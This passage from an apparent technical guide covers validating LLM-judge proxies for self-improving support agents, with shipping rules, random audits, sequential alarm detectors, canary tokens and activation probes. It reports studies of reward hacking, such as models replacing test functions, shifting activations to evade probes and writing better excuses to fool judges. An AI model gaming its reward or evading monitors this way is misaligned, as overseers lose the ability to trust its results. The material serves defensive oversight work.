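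R² = 0.6 × 4/5 × 0.09/0.18 = 0.24,

and might wrongly give up on a useful proxy.

Subtracting the average squared standard error from each observed variance before calculating R² corrects for measurement noise. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as signal in both measurements, the uncorrected R² averaged 0.13 and the corrected R² averaged 0.53. A single corrected estimate was still typically off by 0.17.

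The correction assumes that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, which is reasonable if the judge scores prepared cases and the outcome comes from live customers. If the judge instead scores the same live chats that supply the resolution rate, a week that goes well by chance raises both estimates, so their errors are correlated. In Schultzberg's simulation, when the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the corrected R² averaged 0.86, although the true value was 0.6.

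These figures suit a product with many users. Measuring a resolution rate near 64% with a standard error of 0.3 points takes about 51,000 customers for each version, so a shop with 300 problems a day would need more than 11 months for one experiment. But reliability depends on the size of the error relative to the true effects. If the shop's changes typically move the resolution rate by three points, a standard error of three points gives the same reliability and requires only about 500 customers for each version.

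### Ship, test or discard

Schultzberg then derives a rule for new changes. It ships a change without an experiment if the risk that the change fails to improve the outcome is at most some limit, such as 10%. It discards the change if the risk of losing a real improvement is within the same limit, and sends everything else to a live experiment. The model adds the assumption that true effects follow a normal distribution. If the proxy rises by x, the expected effect on the outcome is

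m(x) = μ_Y + b(x − μ_S),

where μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects on the proxy and the outcome. The slope b is the covariance of the true effects divided by the variance of the measured proxy effect, here 0.465/5 = 0.093. Actual effects scatter around this prediction with a standard deviation of √v = 0.2163.

The rule ships a change if its predicted effect is at least z standard deviations above zero, where z is 1.282 for a 10% risk. Solving for x gives the two thresholds:

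ship above μ_S + (z√v − μ_Y)/b = 0.5 + (1.282 × 0.2163 − 0.05)/0.093 ≈ +2.94

discard below μ_S + (−z√v − μ_Y)/b = 0.5 + (−1.282 × 0.2163 − 0.05)/0.093 ≈ −3.02

In this model, 43% of changes do not improve the outcome. The rule ships about 14% of changes and discards about 6%, so about 80% still need an experiment. The 10% risk applies to a change exactly at the shipping threshold. Changes with larger proxy gains are less risky, so only 4.9% of all shipped changes fail to improve the outcome. Shipped changes raise the outcome by 0.38 points on average, compared with 0.05 for all changes.

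How much work the rule saves depends heavily on the strength of the relationship.

| True R² | Ship above | Discard below | Shipped | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 | −5.36 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 | −3.02 | 13.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 | −1.73 | 27.3% | 16.0% |

A more precise test also lowers the shipping threshold. With an R² of 0.6, halving the proxy's standard error from 1 point to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 2.36, while doubling it from 1 point to 2 raises the threshold to 5.18. If two versions disagree on 15% of cases, achieving a standard error of one point takes about 1,500 paired cases.

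The prediction m(x) shrinks a high score towards the average, much like the earlier rule for the best of 100 candidates. Picking the highest-scoring draft is therefore not a problem in itself, as long as new drafts come from the same population as past ones. That condition is less likely to hold for a self-improving agent, because it learns what the judge rewards. Schultzberg tested a similar situation by drawing one in five changes from a group whose proxy gains meant little for the outcome. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true 0.33, but 26% of shipped changes failed to improve the outcome, even though the rule was meant to limit such failures to 10%.

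An R² can't reveal such a group, because it summarises the average relationship, while the rule depends on what happens at high scores. Ordinary use of the rule won't reveal it either, because shipped changes produce no outcome data unless the operator audits a random share of them.

### When the judge is less accurate on one version

More test cases reduce random error, but not the error that arises when the judge grades the two versions differently. In Schultzberg's example, a judge passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. The old version gives good replies in 63% of cases and the new one in 65%, a true gain of two points. If the judge treats both versions alike, it passes 58.55% of the old replies and 60.25% of the new ones, so the measured gain is 1.7 points, smaller than the true gain but in the right direction. If the measured effect of every past change shrinks by the same factor,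 R² stays the same and the thresholds adjust.

Now suppose the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good replies, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar:

new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

A true gain of 2.0 points now looks like a loss of 0.25, and scoring a million more replies would only make the operator more confident that there was a loss.

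Errors in the other direction are probably more dangerous for a loop. If 65% of replies are good in both versions, but the judge passes 93% of the new version's good replies, the measured gain is 0.03 × 65% = 1.95 points even though the new version is no better. A loop that selects on the judge's verdicts will tend to find changes that produce such false gains. The bias might come from self-preference or from any other feature of the new replies that makes the judge more likely to pass them.

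Staff can measure the bias by grading a sample of replies from both versions and calculating the judge's accuracy on each. To estimate the difference in the judge's pass rates on good replies to within three points, they would need about 870 good replies from each version, which means grading about 1,350 replies from each. If the operator knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points, the measured loss of 0.25 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2, so the operator can hardly tell whether the change helped.

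### Mixing different kinds of change

An operator with few past changes may want to analyse them all together, including edits to the prompt, new skills and replacements of the underlying model. Schultzberg shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose prompt edits lower both the proxy and the outcome by three points on average, and model replacements raise both by three. Within each kind, the two effects vary independently with a variance of 1, so R² is zero. In the combined data, the distance between the two groups adds 9 to both variances and to the covariance, which gives

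R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81.

The proxy's scores separate model replacements from prompt edits, which the operator could already tell apart, but they don't separate good prompt edits from bad ones.

In a less extreme simulation, R² was 0.72 for one kind of change, 0.02 for another, and 0.27 for both kinds combined. Schultzberg took the rule fitted to both kinds together, with a 5% limit, and applied it to the kind with almost no relationship. Under that rule, 9.8% of those changes were shipped, and 10.6% of the shipped changes brought no improvement. Under a rule fitted to that kind alone, shipping would have required a proxy gain of 13.5 points, and every change would have gone to an experiment.

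Prentice made a similar point about medicine. Blood pressure may be a suitable surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be suitable when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. The operator should therefore fix the categories before looking at the results, then check whether the slope is the same in each. Even sensible categories will group together some different kinds of changes. For example, one prompt edit may add a useful instruction and another a reassuring phrase.

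### A trial on 183 headline experiments

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly selected visitors. The outcome was the share of visitors who clicked. He excluded tests with too few views and tests from a period when the random assignment had failed, which left 183 experiments, each comparing two headlines. The proxy was the average of five ratings by GPT-4o-mini, from 0 to 100, of how clearly each headline told readers what they would get.

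The corrected R² was 0.023. Measurement noise can't explain such a low value, because the estimates of both effects were fairly precise and noise would have lowered the measured R² by only about a third from its true value. At a 10% risk, the shipping threshold was 134 points, more than the largest difference the scale allows, so every headline needed an experiment under the rule.

This trial is good evidence that a precisely measured proxy can be nearly useless, and the rule behaved safely in this case. The trial is much weaker evidence about language-model judges in general. The judge rated how informative a headline was, while the outcome was clicks, and a headline may attract clicks by withholding information. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done better. The results also combine ten kinds of headline change, each with only 9 to 27 experiments, which is too few to establish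 or rule out a relationship within any one kind. Because the rule shipped nothing, the trial couldn't test whether the changes it ships are as safe as claimed.

Proxies closer to the outcome can predict it much better. *PROXIMA*, discussed below, summarizes earlier work at Netflix covering 200 experiments with 1,098 versions. Predictions from the first 14 days were 95% consistent with results after 63 days, and launch decisions based on them had a precision of 79%. Both the predictions and the outcomes came from real users' behaviour, so they were more closely related than a judge's reading of a transcript and a real outcome can be.

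### Customers for whom the proxy misleads

A proxy can work on average and still mislead for one group of customers. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a score that takes this into account:

reliability = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F).

C is the correlation between the two effects across experiments, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments in which the effects have the same sign. F, the fragility rate, is the share of customer groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction from the overall outcome.

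The best proxies had a fragility rate of 13% on advertising data from the company Criteo and 68% on data from a short-video platform. They agreed with the outcome's direction in 100% and 97% of experiments, respectively, but a rule that shipped everything would have done equally well, because the outcome was positive in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video experiments.

The experiments were also simulated. Amudala made the 50 advertising experiments by randomly dividing the users in a single trial. These experiments all test the same change, so their results differ only by chance and can't show whether a proxy predicts which of several changes will help. On both datasets, the composite score chose the same proxy as simple correlation did.

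The check is still worth using, with one adjustment. Amudala compares the proxy in each group with the outcome for everyone, because the overall outcome determines whether a change ships. But if a change harms one group and the proxy falls there, this method counts the correct signal as a failure. The support operator should instead compare the judge's mark with the resolution rate in the same group. Suppose a change raises the mark for both refund and parcel problems, while resolutions rise by four points for refunds and fall by five for parcels. If 70% of problems concern refunds, the overall rate rises by 1.3 points and hides the harm. Small groups will often show a reversal by chance, so the operator should rely on one only if it recurs over several changes.

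### Forecasting each modification

A rule based on the proxy's gain ignores what the change actually says. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, built a system that reads each proposed code change and forecasts its effect. They added a forecasting program to the self-rewriting hyperagent design. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent drafts a change to its code.
2. The forecaster, which calls a language model with fixed weights, predicts the result on every task. For coding, it gives probabilities that the agent will solve the task, fail the tests, not finish or submit nothing.
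3. The system adds up the predictions and subtracts the forecaster's average past error. If the result is below the parent's score, the agent sees the forecast and may revise the draft once.
4. The system evaluates the new version, whatever the forecast, and stores the prediction beside the result.

Every five rounds, the agent edits the forecaster based on the forecaster's past errors. The edited version is then tested on the next five changes, which were not available during the edit. It replaces the old version only if its task forecasts are more accurate and its forecasts of the overall score are no less accurate, after allowing for any constant bias.

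The edited forecaster made better task predictions in 19 of 28 coding comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 4% of the time, so the evidence for learning is moderate. On fixed sets of early changes from four domains, the last forecaster used had 8.7% to 24.4% less prediction error than the first. Hiding the code change from the forecaster made its predictions worse, which suggests that the content of an edit helps predict results beyond what the parent's record shows.

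How much the forecasts improved the agents is less certain. On coding, the median of the best score so far, averaged over 40 rounds, was 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 without. With equal spending on computation, the advantage shrank to 10.9%. Part of the gain may come from revising drafts. The forecasting agents scored 4.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than agents that revised every draft without a forecast, but the 95% interval ran from −6.5 to 9.3. The interval for the effect of updating the forecaster, rather than leaving it fixed, also included zero.

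The system forecasts benchmark scores, which are the proxy, but an operator could forecast the outcome in the same way. Before each live experiment, the support operator could record a forecast of the change in resolutions, with a range, and then compare it with the result. The agent should not be able to edit these forecasts, and the operator should test any new forecasting method only on changes made after the method was developed.

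### Working with few past changes

A new loop has hardly any completed experiments, and even a few hundred leave some doubt. Schultzberg ran simulations with an R² of 0.6 and a 5% limit on failures among shipped changes, estimating the rule from logs of different sizes. The failure rate exceeded the limit for 20% of logs of 100 changes, 13% of logs of 200 and 6% of logs of 400. The average failure rate was below the limit at every size, but in the worst case the rate reached 16.8%.

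An R² of 0.6 observed across 20 past changes would be compatible with true values from roughly 0.26 to 0.82, even if the operator had measured every effect perfectly. Under the rule, the operator would ship almost nothing if the true value were at the low end of that range, and about a quarter of all changes if it were at the high end. At this stage the operator should keep using the proxy only to choose which drafts to test on customers.

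The choice of experiments affects how quickly the log becomes useful. Changes with unusually large or small proxy effects are the most useful for estimating the slope, and a change whose effect is four points from the average provides about four times as much information as one two points away. So it makes sense to test some drafts that the judge scores very low as well as those it scores highest, provided the low-scoring drafts pose no serious risk to customers.

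Testing only the changes the judge scores highly can also distort the estimate of R². Suppose the true variances are both 1, the noise variances are both 0.5 and the true R² is 0.6, but the log contains only changes whose proxy score was above average. The observed variance of the proxy effects falls from 1.5 to about 0.55. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.05, and the formula gives an impossible R² of about 2.4. The correction then adjusts the figures to the nearest possible values, which yields an R² of 1. A loop's history can easily have this defect because the gate has already removed the changes with low scores. Schultzberg gives a statistical fix, but the operator must know the exact rule that filtered the log.

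Testing two weeks' accepted drafts together would give the support desk about 26 comparisons a year, each with a larger effect to measure. The resulting rule would apply only to two-week bundles, so the operator still couldn't use it to decide whether to ship one night's edit.

Setting the threshold too low is more harmful than setting it too high, because bad changes then go straight to customers, whereas a high threshold makes some good changes wait for an experiment they didn't need. With a short log, the operator can err on the high side by calculating the threshold for a 5% risk when the real limit is 10%. In Schultzberg's example, this raises the threshold from 2.94 to 3.79 points and cuts the share of changes that ship without an experiment from 14% to 7%.

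## Tripwires that detect when the proxy stops tracking the outcome

Suppose the support operator has logged enough experiments to use Schultzberg's shipping rule. Drafts with large proxy gains now go to customers without a live experiment. This saves work, but nobody measures the outcomes of those drafts. If the agent later learns to raise the proxy without solving more problems, the drafts that skipped the experiment will be the ones that go wrong.

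### Why the remaining experiments can't reveal the break

The drafts that still get an experiment have middling scores, and their outcomes may stay the same while the high-scoring drafts do harm. Schultzberg proves that no analysis of the remaining data can rule this out. The proof starts with a world in which the rule works as promised and changes only the outcomes of drafts above the shipping threshold, so that a share r of them lower the resolution rate by one point and the rest raise it by one point. The proxy scores and the outcomes that the operator measures don't change, so the two worlds leave identical records. Since r can be anything from 0 to 1, those records are compatible with any share of the shipped changes being harmful, from none to all.

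Two monitors that are easy to run can both miss a break between proxy and outcome that affects only high-scoring drafts. The operator could watch the distribution of proxy scores, which would show whether the agent had suddenly begun to produce many high-scoring drafts. The operator could also compare predicted and measured outcomes in the ordinary experiments, which would show whether the proxy had become less reliable for middling drafts. If a gate uses only a sealed test to decide whether to accept each change, there are no ordinary experiments, so the operator can't make this second comparison.

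### Auditing a random share of accepted changes

The remedy is to measure the outcomes of some accepted changes anyway:

1. After the rule accepts a change, a random draw determines whether to audit it. The agent doesn't learn the result.
2. An audited change still ships, but a randomly chosen group of customers keeps the old version for a while.
3. The operator compares the measured effect on resolutions with the effect predicted from the proxy score.
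4. Dividing the difference by its usual size gives a standardised difference, z.
5. The operator adds z to the accumulated evidence and stops the loop if the evidence passes a threshold fixed in advance.

In the notation of the shipping rule, m(x) is the predicted effect of a change that raises the proxy by x points, √v is the scatter of true effects around the prediction, and σ is the standard error of the audit. The standardised difference is

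z = (measured effect − m(x)) / √(v + σ²).

In Schultzberg's example, √v is 0.216 points and σ is 0.3, so the denominator is 0.37. A change that raises the proxy by four points is predicted to raise the resolution rate by 0.38. If the audit measures an effect of −0.10, z is (−0.10 − 0.38)/0.37, or about −1.3. One such result is unremarkable, because z falls below −1.3 about 10% of the time even when the predictions are right.

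The choice of which changes to audit must not depend on anything that hints at the outcome, except the proxy score. If staff audited changes that had already received complaints, they would find bad results even under a sound rule. The audit rate may depend on the proxy score because the prediction already takes the score into account. An operator can therefore audit the highest-scoring changes more often, since an exploit is most likely to appear there.

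### A detector that multiplies the evidence

A simple detector starts at 1 and, after each audit, multiplies its current value by

exp(−Lz − L²/2),

where L is a positive number that the operator chooses beforehand. Outcomes well below the prediction make z negative and the factor greater than 1, and good outcomes shrink the product. The operator raises the alarm when it reaches 20. The table shows six invented audits with L = 1.

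| Audit | z | Factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | −1.8 | 3.67 | 4.06 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 1.49 | 6.05 |
| 4 | +0.2 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 5 | −2.1 | 4.95 | 14.88 |
| 6 | −1.4 | 2.46 | 36.60 |

No single result here is extreme enough to prove anything, but together they trigger the alarm at the sixth audit.

If the predictions are right, z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of exp(−Lz) is then exp(L²/2), so each factor averages 1 and the product has no tendency to grow. As with the stake in the betting gate, the chance that the product reaches 20 at any point in the detector's lifetime is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks it.

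If outcomes fall short of the predictions by δ standard deviations on average, the logarithm of the product grows by Lδ − L²/2 per audit, which is largest when L = δ. The alarm goes off when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3.0. With L = δ, that takes about 6/δ² audits, or about 6 for a shortfall of one standard deviation and 24 for a shortfall of half a standard deviation. The average wait is slightly longer, because the product usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. A loop that accepts 20 changes a week and audits 10% of them gets two results a week, so it would detect these shortfalls in about 3 and 12 weeks.

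In Schultzberg's example, shipped changes should raise the outcome by 0.38 points on average, and a fall of one standard deviation is 0.37 points. So in the three-week case, the shipped changes now bring almost no benefit.

The operator has to choose L before knowing how large the fall will be.

| L | Audits to detect a fall of 1 | Audits to detect a fall of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | No dependable alarm |
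| 0.5 | 8 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 32 |

Setting L too high is worse than setting it too low, because evidence doesn't accumulate when the fall is less than L/2. With L = 0.5, the operator needs only about two more audits to detect a large fall and can still detect the smaller one.

### Breaks that start late

The detector has a serious weakness in that it raises the alarm late if the proxy works well at first. During the good period, the logarithm of the product drifts down by L²/2 per audit, and after a break of the matching size it climbs back at the same rate. Fifty good audits therefore delay the alarm by about fifty audits. At two audits a week, an alarm that should take three weeks would take more than six months.

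One solution is to reset the product to 1 whenever it drops below 1, so that past successes can't offset later failures. This gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms, because a detector that keeps restarting will eventually raise one by chance. Another solution is to run a separate product for every possible starting date and average them, with weights that add up to 1. Each product stays at 1 until its starting date, so the average keeps the 5% limit. If the product that starts at audit k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), the one that starts at audit 51 has a weight of 1/2,652 and must reach about 53,000 to trigger the alarm by itself.

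The table gives approximate waits for a fall of one standard deviation with L = 1.

| Detector | Break at the start | Break after 50 good audits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single product, alarm at 20 | 6 audits | 56 audits | At most 5% ever |
| Restarting, alarm at 20 | 6 audits | 6 audits | One per 118 audits |
| Restarting, alarm at 200 | 11 audits | 11 audits | One per 1,270 audits |
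| Mixture of starting dates, alarm at 20 | 7 audits | 22 audits | At most 5% ever |

At two audits a week, the restarting detector with a threshold of 20 would raise a false alarm about every 14 months. Many operators could accept that rate. If stopping the system is disruptive, raising the threshold to 200 makes false alarms about eleven times rarer and adds only five audits to the time needed to detect a real problem.

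### What audits achieved in a simulation

Schultzberg simulated a loop in which the proxy breaks partway through. In each epoch, the shipping rule judged 150 drafts. From the seventh epoch on, each point of true proxy gain above two lowered the expected outcome by 0.08 points. Before the break, about 5.6% of shipped changes failed to improve the outcome. Afterwards, without audits, 31% failed, or about six of the roughly 19 changes shipped per epoch, although the rule was meant to keep the share below 10%.

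With an audit rate of 40%, a mixture detector caught the break in 96% of runs, at a median of 3.5 epochs after it began, and raised a false alarm before the break in 2.5%. A similar detector that used only the ordinary experiments caught the break in 1.7% of runs and raised a false alarm before it in 4.7%. Measurement noise gave some affected drafts middling scores, so they got ordinary experiments, but there were too few of them for this detector to reliably detect the break.

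Auditing 40% of 19 changes per epoch gives about 27 audits over 3.5 epochs. Detection took longer than the 6 audits in the worked example because the detector had to allow for a break of any size, starting at any time, and because this break didn't affect all changes equally.

An operator could instead use the audits to update the shipping rule, without an alarm. In the simulation, this cut the number of failed changes shipped after the break from 59 to 31 per run, while the detector cut it to 23. But the changes the updated rule still shipped were worse, and 36% of them failed. After the break, no rule based on the proxy alone could have brought the failure rate below 21%, so a better threshold could not replace going back to live experiments.

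The simulation covers one kind of break, with sizes that Schultzberg chose, so the 96% doesn't predict the result for another loop. Comparing it with the 1.7% is more informative because both detectors were tested on the same break.

### When the predictions are slightly wrong

The 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the predictions are right. Schultzberg cautions that the simulation doesn't meet this condition, because it re-estimates the rule's parameters every epoch, so the limit is only a rule of thumb there. Estimating the parameters once, from separate data, doesn't guarantee the limit either. If the predictions are always slightly too high, a detector that looks only for shortfalls accumulates a little false evidence with every audit.

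With L = 1, predictions that are a tenth of a standard deviation too high raise the limit on false alarms from 5% to 9%, and an error of a quarter of a standard deviation raises it to 22%. With L = 0.5, the same quarter error makes a false alarm certain eventually. In the example, that error is only 0.09 points. A log of 200 past changes typically leaves an error of about 0.05 points in the average prediction for shipped changes, so errors large enough to matter are realistic.

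A practical fix is to subtract an allowance from each prediction and raise the alarm only for outcomes that fall below the reduced prediction. An allowance of 0.1 points would absorb most errors of this size, but detecting a fall of one standard deviation would then take about 11 audits instead of 6. Schultzberg suggests that a fully valid detector could track the uncertainty in the parameters as data arrive.

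### How many changes to audit

If the operator audits a share q of accepted changes, detecting a fall of one standard deviation takes about 6/q accepted changes, which is 60 at an audit rate of 10% and 15 at 40%. This number doesn't depend on the loop's speed, so a faster loop triggers the alarm sooner but accepts about as many bad changes before it does.

Schultzberg leaves the best audit rate open, but a rough calculation shows what it depends on. Let C be the cost of an audit, H the harm from one change accepted after a break, and K the average number of accepted changes between breaks. The expected cost per accepted change is qC + 6H/(qK), which is lowest at

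q = √(6H / (KC)).

If a break comes once in 1,000 accepted changes and the harm H equals the audit cost C, the best audit rate is about 8%. If H is ten times C, the best rate is about 24%. An operator can't know K in a new loop, but the audit rate depends on its square root, so a guess that is wrong by a factor of four changes the rate only by a factor of two.

A loop can also detect a fall sooner by spreading the same number of customers over more audits, because a larger audit reduces sampling error but not the natural scatter between changes. In the example, an audit with a quarter of the customers has a standard error of 0.6 points instead of 0.3. Detecting the same fall then takes about 18 audits instead of 6, but the 18 use only as many customers as four and a half large ones. A loop that accepts 20 changes a week could run eight small audits a week instead of two large ones and detect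 the fall in just over two weeks instead of three.

Keeping only a tenth of an audit's customers on the old version limits the number who miss a real improvement, but the audit then needs about 2.8 times as many customers as it would with an even split.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Changes are audited after they are already in use, so the audit doesn't delay them, but the alarm has to wait for the outcome. The support agent's outcome takes seven days, and a loop that accepts 20 changes a week will accept another 20 in that time. If the outcome were repeat purchases within 90 days, the loop would accept about 260 more, and raising the audit rate wouldn't help. When the loop is fast and the outcome is slow, most of the damage comes from this delay. The operator can limit the damage only by accepting fewer changes or by finding an outcome that can be measured sooner.

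An early alarm could count customers who write again within two days. This count is still a proxy for whether the problem was solved, but it comes from real customers and would be hard to improve just by making the transcript look better. The seven-day detector should keep running too, in case the agent learns to delay complaints instead of preventing them.

An audit can't confirm a success until the seventh day, because the customer may still write again. A count taken after three days will miss later failures and look better than the final one, so comparing it with a seven-day prediction would hide a decline. The operator should wait the full seven days or compare three-day results with three-day predictions.

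If the support desk's changes typically move the resolution rate by three points, as in the earlier calculation, an audit takes about 1,000 customers. At 300 problems a day, the shop could run two audits a week, using nearly all its customers. If the agent had four changes accepted each week, the shop could audit half of them, and a fall of one standard deviation (3.7 points here) would take about three weeks of audits plus the seven days to detect. About 16 changes would pass the gate in that time, which is tolerable if the operator can undo them.

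### Watching the correlation or the gap

Simpler signals need less statistical machinery. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, propose two. The Goodhart Divergence Metric is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window of recent outputs. It should be close to 1 if the proxy is sound, and it drifts towards 0 or below as the proxy fails. The Regret Gap is

(rise in proxy reward) − α × (rise in true reward),

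where α converts one scale into the other. The formula takes α from the first tenth of training, on the assumption that the two rewards still move together then.

Sahoo and Shenk trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy rose steadily, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Most of the fall came from missing answers, because the model often reached the length limit before giving the required final "yes" or "no". The correlation stayed near zero during training and ended at −0.02, and the Regret Gap ended at 1.1.

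Both signals pointed in the right direction, though the researchers calculated them after training and had set no alarm threshold. The run also shows that a poor outcome measure can make any tripwire less sensitive. The true reward was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model got 50% right and 40% wrong, an average of +0.10. Afterwards it got about 7% right and 4% wrong, an average of +0.03. Accuracy fell by 43 points, but the true reward fell by only 0.07, because answering at random earns about the same as not answering.

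A correlation can also mislead. It stays the same if every outcome falls by five points, and it can drop harmlessly when all the candidates become similar, because little variation is left to explain. Like R², it is very uncertain when calculated from only 20 or so changes.

The size of the gap can also mislead. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Their model had to explain an access-control program's decisions by naming the features of each request that led the program to allow or block it. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could work out the right reasons for each one exactly. They trained the model on imperfect scores and recorded the exact score of every explanation. The model's exact score was 0.731 at the start.

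| Score used for training | Average gap from the exact score before training | How often it preferred the worse explanation | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the decision is right | 0.629 | 50% | 0.714 |
| Whether the named features suffice to settle the decision | 0.239 | 21% | 0.667 |
| How many of the right features it names | 0.090 | 13% | 0.692 |
| Exact, but treating some similar features as one | 0.034 | 3% | 0.844 |

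The largest gap did little direct damage because nearly every explanation contained the right decision, so nearly all got full marks and the model had almost nothing to learn from. The two scores in the middle rows had smaller gaps but did more harm, because both overrated explanations that named too many features. The model learned to list unnecessary features, in one case naming eight when three settled the decision. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the direction of the gap, the frequency of wrong preferences and a short trial run together predicted what kind of damage would follow. The score in the second row did some harm in all ten further runs, but the amount varied and was clearly distinguishable from chance in only seven.

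An alarm on the gap should therefore trigger only when the true result stalls or falls while the proxy rises. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a test of this kind for robots that choose among several possible movements. In one example, as the number of options increased from 5 to 50, the proxy kept rising while the true score of the chosen movements fell.

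### Planted shortcuts

An older method is to plant a weakness and watch whether the agent exploits it. This doesn't require outcome data, so it can work within a single night. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends canary tokens, which are random values hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look. If one appears in the agent's output, the agent has reached something it shouldn't have, and nobody should trust its score. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants weaknesses systematically, for example by hiding a file with the correct solution. It automatically flags any agent that reads or uses the file, so detection doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of what the agent was doing. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies a similar method to command-line tasks.

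The support operator could add a sealed case about an order that doesn't exist and record a refund of $3,718.46 as the right answer. No shop policy leads to that figure, so a candidate that gives it has probably found the stored answers. Wahi used a similar impossible case. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that passing such a case is a warning sign, not proof of cheating, because a fault in the scoring software could produce the same result. An agent that exploits the test selectively might also avoid the planted case.

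If a planted shortcut brings no more reward than doing the task, the fact that a model ignores it is weak evidence that the model won't game its reward. In *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026), researchers trained a model to write database queries and planted a table containing answers to half the questions. The model never read the table in 360 attempts, so they trained it on example queries that did. It then read the table in 16.9% of its test answers. Further training on a reward that the stored answers could satisfy cut this to 2.1%. Queries that read the table received an average reward of 0.65, compared with 0.88 for queries that didn't, so training favoured the latter. The paper concludes that the shortcut has to bring more reward than solving the task, for instance on questions that the model can't solve.

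Planted shortcuts also miss gaming that stays within the rules. For example, a candidate can game the proxy by ending its chats with a warm assurance, without reading a hidden file or editing a test.

### Monitors of internal activations

An operator who runs the model on their own machines can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Small classifiers called probes can be trained to recognise patterns in these numbers. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* uses probes to estimate whether a model is cheating at each word fragment it writes. *Breaking Bad* (2026) instead finds an internal state that precedes cheating, without using any examples of cheating. If this also works for stronger agents, it could warn operators about exploits that nobody has seen before.

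A probe adds little when the cheating is easy to see. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports probes that detected cheating almost perfectly, but the model was copying a value from its prompt, and a text search would have caught that. For agents that act over many steps, *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* concludes that a monitor needs information about the agent's situation as well as its activations.

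Most companies that rent a model can't see its activations. Even if they could, a probe for cheating might miss an agent that mistakes warm assurances for good service without trying to cheat, so detecting that mistake requires measuring the outcome.

### Keeping the alarm out of the reward

Penalising an agent whenever a monitor fires can fail to stop it from cheating. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on a small model that solved programming problems and could cheat by replacing the test function. They penalised the model when a probe or a language-model judge flagged a solution, but most runs still ended in cheating. They ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

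With the probe, the model first used the kinds of cheating that the probe already missed. Later its activations shifted so that the probe detected less of the cheating, even though the only feedback was an ordinary penalty. With the judge, the model gave better excuses for its cheating. The share of cheats with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%.

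Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by taking the correct verdicts and reversing some at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors gave the model no pattern to exploit. A monitor's accuracy before it becomes part of the reward therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy afterwards, and when a monitor flags little, the model may have learned to evade it.

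Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), activation-based penalties suppressed a forbidden shortcut within about ten updates while honest performance improved. The original monitor became less reliable in some cases, but newly fitted probes worked well at every stage. However, refitting requires new, correctly labelled examples, so it depends on the same supply of ground truth as the audits.

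Penalising confirmed cheats can also work if the confirmation comes from a strong check. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 solutions to each programming problem and ran the full tests on about a third of the solutions that had passed a cheap check. When they started with the problems that had the fewest passing solutions, where an undetected cheat gains the most, cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten training steps. When they chose problems at random, 36–52% of solutions were still cheats late in training. Their analysis assumes that the full tests are reliable and that the tests' errors don't depend on what the model has learned, a condition that a probe or a language-model judge doesn't meet.

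These targeted checks catch more cheats per check than a tripwire does, but they provide little information about how accepted changes turn out on average. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a large training run at Xiaomi, describes a similar combination. The developers regularly reviewed records of the agent's work for new shortcuts, while an automatic grader removed the reward from confirmed cheats. The share of confirmed cheats stayed below 2%, but that figure excludes any that went undetected.

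An operator can use both methods by reserving a random sample of audits that never affects the reward. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a one-way channel for this kind of monitoring. The monitor records what the agent does, sends its findings only to people, and stores nothing where the agent could read it. The support agent's transcripts, prompt and memory should therefore not include the audit results or the detector's current value.

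Hiding the probes from the agent isn't enough if the gate also uses their results. An operator who rejects every draft that sets off a probe is selecting each night for drafts that don't set it off, even if the agent never learns why a draft failed. A detector that stops the whole loop once or twice a year creates far less of this selection pressure.

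## What to do after an alarm: rollback, repair and restart

When the detector raises an alarm, the support operator knows that recent outcomes have fallen short of the predictions, but not which change is to blame. A sensible response has seven steps:

1. Stop accepting changes, including new memories and skills, and save a copy of the whole system.
2. Measure the outcome again with fresh customers.
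3. Find the last version that a ground-truth measurement supports.
4. Restore that version.
5. Repair the proxy that let the bad changes through.
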